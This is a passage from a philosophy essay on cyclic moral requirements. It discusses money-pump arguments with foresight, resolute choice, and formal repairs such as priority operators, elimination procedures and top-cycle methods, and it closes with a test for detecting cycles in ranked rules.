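The third assumption is the easiest to attack. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that someone who foresees the later trades can refuse to trade. *Backward induction* is the usual way to make this precise. The agent predicts what she would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide what to do at the choice before it, and so on back to the first.

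The rescuer would accept the last offer if she reached it, so accepting the second offer would leave her with plan A for $30, while declining it would leave her with C for $10. C is two points safer, so she must decline. The first offer is therefore a choice between C for $10 and A for nothing, and she must take C. She pays only once and ends with a plan that her rules rank above the one she started with.

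Many philosophers thought that this disposed of the money pump. But Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a version that works on people who look ahead. The exploiter is now persistent: there will be three offers whatever the agent does, and any offer she declines comes back at the next stage. What the rescuer ends up with depends only on how many times she accepts:

| Swaps accepted | Result |
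|---|---|
| 0 | A for nothing |
| 1 | C for $10 |
| 2 | B for $20 |
| 3 | A for $30 |

Each result is required over the one above it, so she will accept at the last stage whatever she has done before. Since she knows this, declining at the second stage would only mean one swap fewer in total, so she must accept there too. By the same reasoning, declining at the first stage would leave her with B for $20 instead of A for $30, so she accepts all three offers, knowing the outcome. Rabinowicz proves that this holds for any number of rounds.

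Backward induction has a weakness, however. To predict what would happen if she declined the first offer, the rescuer must assume she would do her duty at every later stage. But she could only reach those stages by failing to do her duty at the first, and someone who has just failed might well fail again. If she can't rely on that prediction, it is unclear what she should do at the start.

### A decision tree with the payment first

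Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this difficulty by arranging the offers so that accepting any of them ends the series. In the rescuer's version, she again starts with plan A, and the depot makes these offers:

1. She can pay $30 to keep plan A and hear no more offers.
2. If she declines, she can swap A for B, free of charge.
3. If she declines again, she can swap A for C, free of charge. If she declines this too, she keeps A for nothing.

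Reading the tree from the end gives the following results:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C: 1% risk, one saved | A: 3% risk, three saved | Accept, because C is two points safer |
| Second | B: 2% risk, two saved | C, by the row above | Accept, because B saves one more |
| First | A for $30: 3% risk, three saved | B, by the row above | Accept, because A saves one more |

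She pays $30 for a plan that she could have kept by saying no three times.

This argument does not assume that she would trust herself after a mistake. Suppose it would be right to decline the first offer. She would then reach the second with no reason to doubt herself. If it would be right to decline that as well, she would expect to do her duty at the third offer and take C. But B is required over C, so declining the second offer would be wrong, and she would take B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave her with B. Since A for $30 is required over B, it cannot be right to decline the first offer either.

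Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the tree to go round the cycle many times, with each option costing a cent more than the next, so that the agent loses over a million dollars. The rescuer's depot could charge her a million dollars at the first offer, without such a long tree, because money ranks below lives.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight reply differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified set of trades, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not find this approach quite satisfactory. Gustafsson's *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024) cites works by Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick, from 2020 and 2022, as signs that the refutation of the foresight reply has not caught on.

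### Sticking to a plan

The rescuer could avoid all these payments by deciding at the start where she wants to end up and refusing every offer that leads elsewhere. Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice*.

Before the rescuer can stick to a plan, she needs one worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and *vicious* if none is. By non-dominance, the rescuer's cycle is vicious, so there is no plan she may resolve to follow. If she instead applies the safety rule to all three plans together and then counts lives, the cycle is benign and she should aim for B. In the tree above, she would refuse to pay and then accept the free swap.

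Another of Gustafsson's pumps works even if the rescuer uses this method. Suppose a lottery will assign her A, B or C with equal chances. The depot will then offer her a single swap for $20: C if she has drawn A, A if she has drawn B, and B if she has drawn C. She must accept in each case, so she is certain to pay $20, and her chance of ending up with each plan is still one in three. Before the draw, the depot offers to cancel the swap for $10. She does better to pay the $10, because she could keep whatever she draws for free only by refusing a swap that it is her duty to accept. Her method of choosing among three plans doesn't help, because after the draw she has only two to choose between.

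Gustafsson examines several accounts of how resolute people manage to keep to their plans, and rejects them all:

- If the agent follows the plan although she now prefers not to, she acts irrationally at that moment.
- If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she escapes only by giving up the cyclic preferences, which is what the argument said she should do.
- If adopting the plan makes it impossible to depart from it, she has an extra option that was not in the original tree, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast.
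- If she cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is hard to see why, since a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything.

The last objection is weaker for duties than for preferences, because some past acts create duties. If the rescuer has promised the three people on route A that she is coming, she has a reason to refuse C that a mere decision would not give her. But the promise ends the cycle only if it is strong enough that C is no longer required over A. Otherwise, she must still swap A for C.

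Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute choice but denies that rationality requires it. Being able to bind one's later self is a useful skill, which people have to different degrees. Someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment.

### One choice among all three

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the money pump does not need an exploiter or a series of trades. If Mr S. could choose among all three posts at once, he would prefer another post to whichever he took. Levy replies that this does not follow from Mr S.'s preferences between pairs. John Broome's Maurice has cyclic preferences between Rome, the mountains and home, but could happily choose Rome from all three. Levy traces the mistaken inference to an assumption about consistency across different sets of options, for which Sen's property alpha is enough.

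Maurice's wish not to be a coward is a sensible explanation for his cycle. Levy accepts that some cycles have no such explanation, but argues that even someone with one of those may choose among the three options without relying on her preferences between pairs, for example by picking at random. She would then have cyclic preferences without being doomed to dissatisfaction. Levy concludes that the argument fails whether it is applied over time or at a single time.

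In the rescuer's case, the argument about a single choice is the same as the prohibition dilemma. It doesn't involve money, so nobody can object that she only stands to lose money. It depends on non-dominance, and Levy's reply amounts to rejecting that principle. The same reply is much less effective against the pumps that work over time. As Rabinowicz says of the persistent exploiter, the agent only ever faces pairs of options, so it doesn't matter whether she could choose sensibly from the full set.

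### From preferences to obligations

Preferences are supposed to help people get what they want, so a set of preferences is open to serious criticism if acting on it leads to a pointless loss. Duties do not have that purpose. An honest trader may lose money to dishonest ones year after year and still have a duty to be honest. The rescuer's $30 loss might likewise mean only that her rules are expensive to follow.

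Rabinowicz doubts that even preferences are irrational just because they make an agent exploitable, since we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. Suppose a woman expects someone to brainwash her into doubting a well-supported claim. She is right not to let this future doubt lower her confidence now. Yet a bookmaker can guarantee her a loss by offering her bets today and after the brainwashing, each fair by her opinion at the time.

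The comparison is imperfect, as Rabinowicz admits, because someone with cyclic preferences does not expect her judgement to get worse. Rabinowicz adds the case of a couple who share their money. Of three goods, the wife likes y best, then x, then z, while the husband prefers z to y. An exploiter can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x, although neither of them has cyclic preferences. Perhaps one person at different times is like this couple. Brian Hedden draws a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson replies that the players in that dilemma want different things, whereas someone with stable cyclic preferences wants the same things throughout. The rescuer also follows the same rules at every offer, so her loss cannot be due to a change of mind.

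The loss can also fall on other people. Suppose each plan saves ten times as many people: thirty, twenty and ten. At the first offer in the tree, the rescuer can confirm plan A by radio instead of paying $30, but one of the thirty will drown while she does so. If she declines, she will end up with B, as before. A now saves twenty-nine people and B saves twenty, so she must confirm. One person dies whom she could have saved at no extra risk to herself. Her rules require saving thirty over saving twenty-nine when the risks are equal, yet they forbid the only course that would save thirty, because it involves refusing C at the end. This loss falls on the people whom the second rule protects, so it is no longer enough to say that doing one's duty can leave a person worse off.

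Wu describes a similar result for limited aggregation, with no exploiter and no fees. An agent has to make three choices about people on different islands:

| Day | Choice | What she must save |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | the arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | the fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | the life |

By Wednesday she has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had chosen the other way each day, she would have saved exactly twice as many of each. Foresight does not help her, because no choice affects the later ones, so she could do better only by failing in her duty.

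Wu thinks the agent has to settle how duties over time work. On the *Immediate Perspective*, she considers only what the present choice affects, and does her duty each day. On the *Planning Perspective*, she compares whole sequences of choices and saves the larger groups. Joe Horton objects to both. He finds it odd that, on the first, she would have to save the people she must abandon when choosing day by day if she could instead make all three choices on Monday. On the second, what she should do on Monday could depend on whether her weak heart will last until Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection relies on the perspective that the other objection attacks, so neither shows that limited aggregation is false.

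This makes cyclic requirements coherent, but either perspective has a drawback. If the Immediate Perspective is correct, the rescuer does nothing wrong when she confirms plan A and a person drowns. If the Planning Perspective is correct, she may refuse C at the last offer even though C is required over A, so the requirements no longer hold at every step. Defenders of cycles can point out that in other parts of morality, too, steps that are each required sometimes lead to a bad result overall. In one of Wu's examples, you must accept one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but you cannot be morally required to accept decades of pain on the same terms. That long sacrifice would at least help a great many people, though, while the death on route A helps nobody.

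### When no one has to go round

A weak intransitivity can also lead an agent in a circle, but it cannot force her to complete it. Suppose you are on the bench in Kamm's example and have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You must pay $5 for a taxi to the restaurant. You may then pay another $5 to go to the collapsing building and save the stranger. Once lunch is over, you may pay $5 more to return to the bench, because you are not required to sacrifice both arms for the rescue. You have spent $15 and done nothing for anyone. But only the first trip was compulsory, and you could have stayed at lunch or gone through with the rescue.

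Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and thinks it is a poor way to exploit people, since they may stop at a point that suits them rather than the exploiter. People can also use the optional steps for their own purposes, as the manuscript writer does when he borrows from a loan shark.

It is less clear what, if anything, someone who goes all the way round the cycle has done wrong. Bales and Benn (2020), in *Supererogation and sequence*, discuss the principle that a series of acts can be morally amiss only if one of the acts in it is. They describe Sara, who gives birthday presents to 99 of her 100 colleagues. She had no duty to give anyone a present, yet something is wrong with leaving out just one person. Bales and Benn see two reasonable explanations. One is that earlier acts may make a later one wrong, so that Sara owes the last colleague a present once the others have had theirs.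 The other, which they favour, is that there may be moral rules for whole sequences, which a person can break without doing anything wrong at any particular moment.

For preferences, Gustafsson argues that the first choice is the irrational one. Bales and Benn retell Martin Peterson's example of Lydia, who swaps a discounted Chinese meal for a pizza and then swaps the pizza for the same Chinese meal at full price. She has no preference between the meals in either swap. If she knew she would be offered both swaps, Gustafsson's argument implies that the first was irrational even if she then keeps the pizza, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she does later.

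A moral version of this would be far too strict. Suppose that after leaving the restaurant for the collapsing building, you could still turn back and arrive late for lunch. You would then be free either to save the stranger or to keep your friend waiting for nothing. If the mere possibility of turning back made it wrong to set out, it would be wrong to leave lunch for any rescue you were free to abandon. Both of Bales and Benn's explanations avoid this, since under either one, a person who sets out and then saves the stranger is not at fault.

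## The cases compared, and the repairs that fit each

The eight cases depart from a complete ranking in different places, so a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

| Case | Rules, strongest first | Departure from a complete ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood rescue | Rescuer's safety; people saved | Safety ignores differences of up to one point | Strict cycle |
| Life, legs or fingers | Gravest claim; greatest total | Gravity decides only between claims that are far enough apart | Strict cycle |
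| Emergency room | Spouses' agreement; need | The agreement covers one pair | Strict cycle |
| Three buyers | Knowledge of an earlier sale; recording; date of purchase | The rule about knowledge covers one pair | Strict cycle |
| Duress | Own body; the bank's interest; own manuscript | The owner may give up his own safety | Weak intransitivity |
| Lunch promise | Own arms; the rescue; the promise | Self-protection is a prerogative | Weak intransitivity |
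| Trolley | Not using a person's body; saving more lives or harming the man less | The ban covers one pair | Strict cycle of reasons, but a weak intransitivity if turning the trolley is optional |
| Three officers | Colonel; Major; Captain | Obeying the Captain triggers the Colonel's order | Conflict within one situation, and a true loop in the storeroom variant |

In all five strict cycles, the strongest rule is the defective one, and weaker rules settle the pairs it leaves open. In Duress and the lunch promise, the agent always has something she may do, so these cases need a repair only if intransitive permissions are objectionable in themselves. The officers' orders need a better procedure for working out duties, such as Optimization, rather than a new ranking.

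Redescribing the options, as some philosophers do with the trolley, changes what the rules compare. The repairs below leave the options alone.

### Treating silence as incomparability

The emergency-room doctor ranks a pair of patients by need whenever the spouses' agreement does not cover that pair. Chomicki (2002), in *Preference Queries*, defines a way of combining database preferences in which the weaker preference decides unless the stronger one applies. This can turn two transitive preferences into an intransitive one. If the stronger preference ranks only *a* above *b*, and the weaker ranks only *b* above *c*, neither ranks *a* above *c*. With the doctor's two rules, a search for a patient whom no other patient outranks would return an empty list.

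The *priority operator*, which Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens defined in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, avoids this by distinguishing a tie from silence. With two rules, option x ranks at least as high as option y if either of these conditions holds:

- Both rules place x at least as high as y.
- The stronger rule places x strictly above y.

If x does not rank at least as high as y, nor y as high as x, they are incomparable. *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) works out the result for every combination of verdicts:

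| Stronger rule | Weaker rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Places x above y | Anything | x above y |
| Rates them level | Places x above y | x above y |
| Rates them level | Rates them level | Level |
| Rates them level | Silent | Incomparable |
| Silent | Anything | Incomparable |

The last row breaks the triage cycle. Because the agreement does not mention the stranger, need has no effect on the two pairs that include him, and in each pair the doctor may treat either patient first. If all three arrive together, she may start with the wife or the stranger.

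The operator never produces a strict cycle as long as each rule is transitive, even if some are incomplete. Suppose that in the combined ranking x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. If the stronger rule strictly separates either pair, it places x strictly above z. If it separates neither, both rules place x at least as high as z. Either way, x is at least as high as z in the combined ranking.

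The 2007 note gives a short proof, for two rules, of a uniqueness result like that of Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens. One of its conditions is hard to accept in the emergency room case. It requires that if one rule overrules another on any pair, it does so on every pair that neither rule rates as equal, and failing to rank a pair counts as a verdict. The agreement overrules need between the spouses, so it must also overrule need between the husband and the stranger, where its verdict is that the two men cannot be compared.

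This contradicts doctrinal unanimity, under which need must decide between the two men. One must therefore choose whether a stronger rule's silence blocks weaker rules, which prevents strict cycles, or lets them fill the gap, which allows such cycles. Blocking makes sense if the silence is deliberate, as when the drafters of a charter leave two duties unranked because they think no ranking is justified. It makes much less sense for a private agreement, because two spouses could then suspend the triage rules for everyone they are compared with, and the doctor could treat the wife before a stranger with far worse injuries.

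The repair leaves the verdicts weakly intransitive. A doctor who prefers to treat the worst injuries first whenever she is free to will still choose the husband over the stranger, the stranger over the wife and, because of the agreement, the wife over the husband. The repair only ensures that she has a permissible choice when all three are present.

In the flood case, the repair defeats the purpose of the tolerance. We would have to treat plans within one point of each other as incomparable in safety, since treating them as equally safe makes the safety rule intransitive. But then the number of people saved would count only between plans with exactly the same risk, and the rescuer could choose C over B even though B saves one more person.

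The operator can also handle rules of equal rank. According to *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, the two operators "but" and "on the other hand" are enough to express any arrangement of priorities. "But" ranks one rule above another, and "on the other hand" ranks them equally. If the agreement and need ranked equally, they would conflict over the spouses, and all three pairs would be incomparable.

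### Eliminating options rule by rule

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, ask how someone with a tolerance like the rescuer's could choose from more than two options. Their procedure takes three steps:

1. Start with all the options.
2. Apply the strongest rule. Drop every option that another option on the list beats by more than the tolerance.
3. Apply the next rule to the survivors in the same way, and continue down the list.

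With finitely many options, at least one option survives each round, because no option can beat the one that scores highest in that round. In the flood case, the safety round eliminates plan A, which is two points riskier than C. Plan B is only one point riskier than C, so it survives, and it then beats C by saving one more person.

The same procedure gives an answer in every strict cycle:

| Case | Dropped first | Chosen | Requirement or reason that it reverses |
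|---|---|---|---|
| Flood rescue | A | B | A over B |
| Life, legs or fingers | Fingers | Legs | Fingers over legs |
| Emergency room | Husband | Stranger | Husband over stranger |
| Three buyers | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | Buyer 2 over Buyer 3 |
| Trolley | Push the man | Turn the trolley | Push over turn |

In each row, the option dropped first is the only one that beats the eventual winner. Dropping it lets the procedure escape the cycle but also makes the procedure violate contraction consistency. Without plan C, nothing eliminates A at the first stage, so the rescuer must take A instead of B. Someone who wanted her to take B could arrange it by keeping the boat for plan C ready, although she would never use it.

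Voorhoeve defends this kind of dependence for the hospital by appealing to respect for the dying person, but it is hard to think of a similar defence for the rescuer. The rescuer's answer also changes if staying on the bank counts as an option. Staying carries no risk, so A and B are both more than one point riskier than the safest option. Safety eliminates them, and she must take C. In effect, the tolerance has become a fixed allowance above the safest option available. That may be a sensible rule for a rescue service, but it abandons the idea that one extra point of risk never outweighs saving another person.

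The order of the rules can also matter more when all three boxes of Christmas ornaments are compared at once than when they are compared in pairs. Elimination selected box 3 when red came first and green second. If green comes first, box 3 is eliminated and box 1 wins on red. If blue comes first, box 1 is eliminated and box 2 wins on green. The person needs a good reason for ranking the colours as she does, since the ranking now determines which box she chooses.

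The procedure does worst in the trolley case. The ban on using people eliminates the push, because the bystander could leave the trolley alone. She must then turn the trolley, which kills the man the ban was supposed to protect, even though he would have survived the push.

Manzini and Mariotti present elimination as a model of how people with limited powers of reasoning choose, not as a standard of how they ought to choose. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, their earlier paper, uses the same idea to explain the circular choices that psychologists have observed. Their later paper proves that for any pattern of choices between pairs, however circular, some list of such rules reproduces it, provided that the options can be counted off one by one. Each rule need only sort options into good, neutral and bad, with good beating bad and neutral beating neither. This flexibility is useful to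 a psychologist, but it means that elimination gives a moral theory no grounds for criticising a set of verdicts on pairs. The rules and their order need a separate defence.

### Permitting the whole cycle

Majority voting can also produce cycles, with most voters preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A. One response in voting theory is to select the *top cycle*, which contains every option that can reach all the others through a chain of wins. A reaches C, for example, because A beats B and B beats C. In a strict cycle of three, every option qualifies, so the rescuer may take any of her plans and the doctor may start with any patient.

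Manzini and Mariotti mention economists who use the top cycle to derive choices from circular preferences, but reject it for their own purposes because it discards the order of the rules. The method keeps every verdict on pairs and does not arbitrarily favour any member of the cycle, but it violates contraction consistency more often than elimination does. The rescuer may take A when all three plans are open, but not when only A and C are. Each of the other two plans is also permitted when all three are open, but not when the only alternative is a particular rival.

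Permitting everything is more natural when the cycle concerns what is better instead of what is required. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz imagines someone who must give $20 to one of 26 charities. Each charity is better than the next, and the last is better than the first. Muñoz suspects that such cycles are impossible but considers what would follow if they were not. He thinks that every gift would be permissible and that none would go beyond the call of duty, since a donor who kept switching to a better charity would eventually do worse than at the start. This is consistent, because people are often free to do less than the best. The rescuer lacks that freedom, since she must take C when only A and C are open.

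The top cycle can also permit a pointless loss. In the version where plans A, B and C save thirty, twenty and ten people, let plan D be plan A carried out after a delay in which one person drowns. A beats D, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. D therefore beats every other plan either directly or through a chain, so the top cycle includes it, and the rescuer may choose D even though A would save one more person.

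A stricter method, the *uncovered set*, solves this problem. An option belongs to it if it can reach every other option in at most two wins. D needs three wins to reach A, so the rescuer may not choose it, while A, B and C still qualify. But the method has a different problem if her options are A, B, C and staying on the bank. Staying beats A and B, and reaches C through B, so it belongs to the uncovered set as well as to the top cycle. She may therefore stay, although C would save ten people within the tolerance.

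Campbell Brown proposed this repair for the hospital case, but there it permits saving the fingers, as Mann objected. It seems better suited to the case of the three buyers, since a court could draw lots for the plot. But this would give Buyer 2, who knew about an earlier sale, the same chance as Buyer 3, who did not.

### Putting everything on one scale

A law or moral theory could instead be option-stratified, with a fixed score for each option. This prevents both kinds of intransitivity, satisfies alpha, beta and gamma, and rules out any series of swaps that would leave the agent with the option they started with, but worse off. Utilitarians defend such a scale in ethics. Kaplow and Shavell argue for something similar in law, where they want judgements of welfare to replace principles of fairness.

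The trolley illustrates the price. Let each death count for −10, the loss of the man's legs for −5, and the use of his body as a means for a further penalty *p*. Leaving the trolley alone scores −50, turning it scores −10, and pushing the man scores −5 − *p*. The ranking depends on *p*:

| Penalty for using someone | Order | Verdict lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | push, turn, leave | Leave the trolley alone rather than push |
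| Between 5 and 45 | turn, push, leave | Leave rather than push, and push rather than turn |
| Above 45 | turn, leave, push | Push rather than turn |

No penalty preserves all three verdicts. We could apply the penalty only when the man would otherwise be safe, but then the push's score would depend on the alternative.

A fixed score also cannot represent the absence of a preference between two options. Chomicki gives the example of a customer who prefers cheaper copies of the same book but has no preference between different books. Three vendors sell one book for $13.50, $14.75 and $18.80, and a different book costs $7.30. If a lack of preference means an equal score, the different book has the same score as each of the three copies, so the copies must all have the same score, even though the customer prefers the cheapest. The emergency-room doctor has the same difficulty with the stranger.

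Even someone who wants to weigh everything may be unable to. Manzini and Mariotti point out that people can make only a limited number of trade-offs at once. A house buyer might combine price and location into a single index, but would probably still ignore small differences in the index when one house was much larger. The buyer would then be applying a tolerance to the index, which can bring cycles back.

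For weak intransitivities, the objection is that a single scale cannot make a permission depend on how much the agent stands to lose. This is Katz and Sandroni's nonresponsiveness problem. A looser scale partly avoids it. Muñoz considers giving each option a range of scores and forbidding an option only if its whole range lies below that of another. This fits the duress case if robbing the bank ranges from 1 to 4, losing the manuscript from 5 to 6, and suffering burns from 3 to 7. The writer must then lose the manuscript rather than rob the bank, because its range is wholly above the robbery's, but the range for burns overlaps both of the others.

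Ranges describe the intransitivity without removing it, and they cannot describe every case. If A's range is wholly above B's and C's is wholly above D's, then A's must be wholly above D's or C's wholly above B's. This rule fails when the passer-by can go to lunch, sit on the bench, or lose her arms to save one or both children. Lunch rules out the bench, and saving both rules out saving one, but lunch does not rule out saving one, and saving both does not rule out the bench. Muñoz's prerogatives supply the second dimension that such cases need.

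### Accepting the dilemma

One can also keep the rules and their verdicts, and accept that every act is forbidden when only the members of a strict cycle are available. This preserves every requirement on pairs, and it also preserves non-dominance, and with it alpha and gamma.

Katz and Sandroni come close to defending this course when they discuss Amartya Sen's *liberal paradox*, a conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle. In Sen's best-known example, there is one copy of a racy book. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread. The comparisons form a cycle:

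- *The prude reads it, or nobody does.* The prude has a right to decide what he reads, so nobody should read it.
- *Nobody reads it, or the acquaintance does.* The acquaintance has the same right, so he should read it.
- *The acquaintance reads it, or the prude does.* Both prefer that the prude read it, so by the Pareto principle he should.

Many people have concluded that we must give up either the rights or the Pareto principle. Katz and Sandroni reply that we may be able to keep both, since every plausible legal system produces cycles and tolerates them. But many of their examples, such as duress, are only weakly intransitive, and a legal system can easily tolerate those. The book case produces a strict cycle, and one of its three outcomes has to happen.

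If the case is a dilemma, any choice is wrong, and the doctor still has no guidance on whom to treat first. If she should treat the stranger, because the agreement rules out the husband and need then favours the stranger, she is using elimination. If she may choose anyone, she is using the top cycle. She could also follow Mann's rule and choose the option with the least serious defeat. Accepting the dilemma postpones the choice among these methods, but it adds a point they leave out, that the patients who wait have a justified complaint.

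Such complaints are easiest to deal with when someone else caused the cycle. The dishonest seller owes compensation to the two buyers who do not get the plot. Creditors can share a fund under one of the methods courts have devised, but patients cannot share first place in the queue. Penalising the doctor for breaking a rule she could not avoid breaking would also be unfair, so a legal system that accepts the dilemma needs to excuse her. Better still, the legislature could change one of the rules, as the US Congress did with tax liens.

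### A test for cycles

It is easier to change a rule before anyone depends on it. The following test finds strict cycles in a set of ranked rules:

1. List the options and every pair of them. There are three pairs for three options, six for four and ten for five.
2. For each pair, go down the rules from the strongest until one of them separates the two options. Write down the winner and the rule that decided. If no rule does, both options are permitted.
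3. Cross out every option that never loses. Then look only at the remaining options, cross out any that no longer lose, and repeat.
4. If this removes everything, there is no strict cycle. Otherwise, start from any remaining option, move to one that beats it, and continue until an option comes up twice. The steps between its two appearances form a closed path.
5. Find the strongest rule that decided a pair on the path. This rule is defective. If it ranked all the options completely and transitively, it would place each one at least level with the next all the way round, and at least one strictly higher, which is impossible.

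One can also look for weak intransitivities by checking, for each case in which C is required over A, whether some B is permitted against C while A is permitted against B.

A test that finds no cycle shows only that the tested options contain none, so it helps to include options likely to produce one. For a rule with limited scope, a suitable test uses two options that the rule covers and the next rule ranks in the opposite order, plus a third that the first rule does not cover and the next rule ranks between them. For a rule with a tolerance, a suitable test uses three options, ordered from safest to least safe, where each is within the tolerance of the next but the first and last are further apart, and the weaker rule favours the less safe option in each neighbouring pair.

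Suppose a laboratory has one microscope and two rules for sharing it. The stronger rule is that, within a research group, the student with the earlier thesis deadline goes first. The weaker rule is that the earlier booking goes first. Four students want to use it:

| Student | Research group | Thesis deadline | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Plants | May | Monday |
| Omar | Cells | June | Tuesday |
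| Petra | Insects | April | Wednesday |
| Ruth | Cells | March | Thursday |

The six pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Goes first | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Omar | Lewis | Booking |
| Lewis and Petra | Lewis | Booking |
| Lewis and Ruth | Lewis | Booking |
| Omar and Petra | Omar | Booking |
| Omar and Ruth | Ruth | Deadline |
| Petra and Ruth | Petra | Booking |

Lewis never loses, so we cross him out. Each of the others still loses to someone. Ruth beats Omar, Petra beats Ruth, and Omar beats Petra. The laboratory can let Lewis go first, but it won't be able to decide who goes next.

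The deadline rule is the strongest on the path, and it covers only Omar and Ruth. Applying it to all four students would give the order Ruth, Petra, Lewis, Omar, but bookings would then count only between students with the same deadline. A smaller change is to let Ruth and Omar swap places in the booking order, as the spouses could in the queue for treatment. This gives Lewis, Ruth, Petra, Omar, and Petra loses nothing if Ruth's session is no longer than Omar's.
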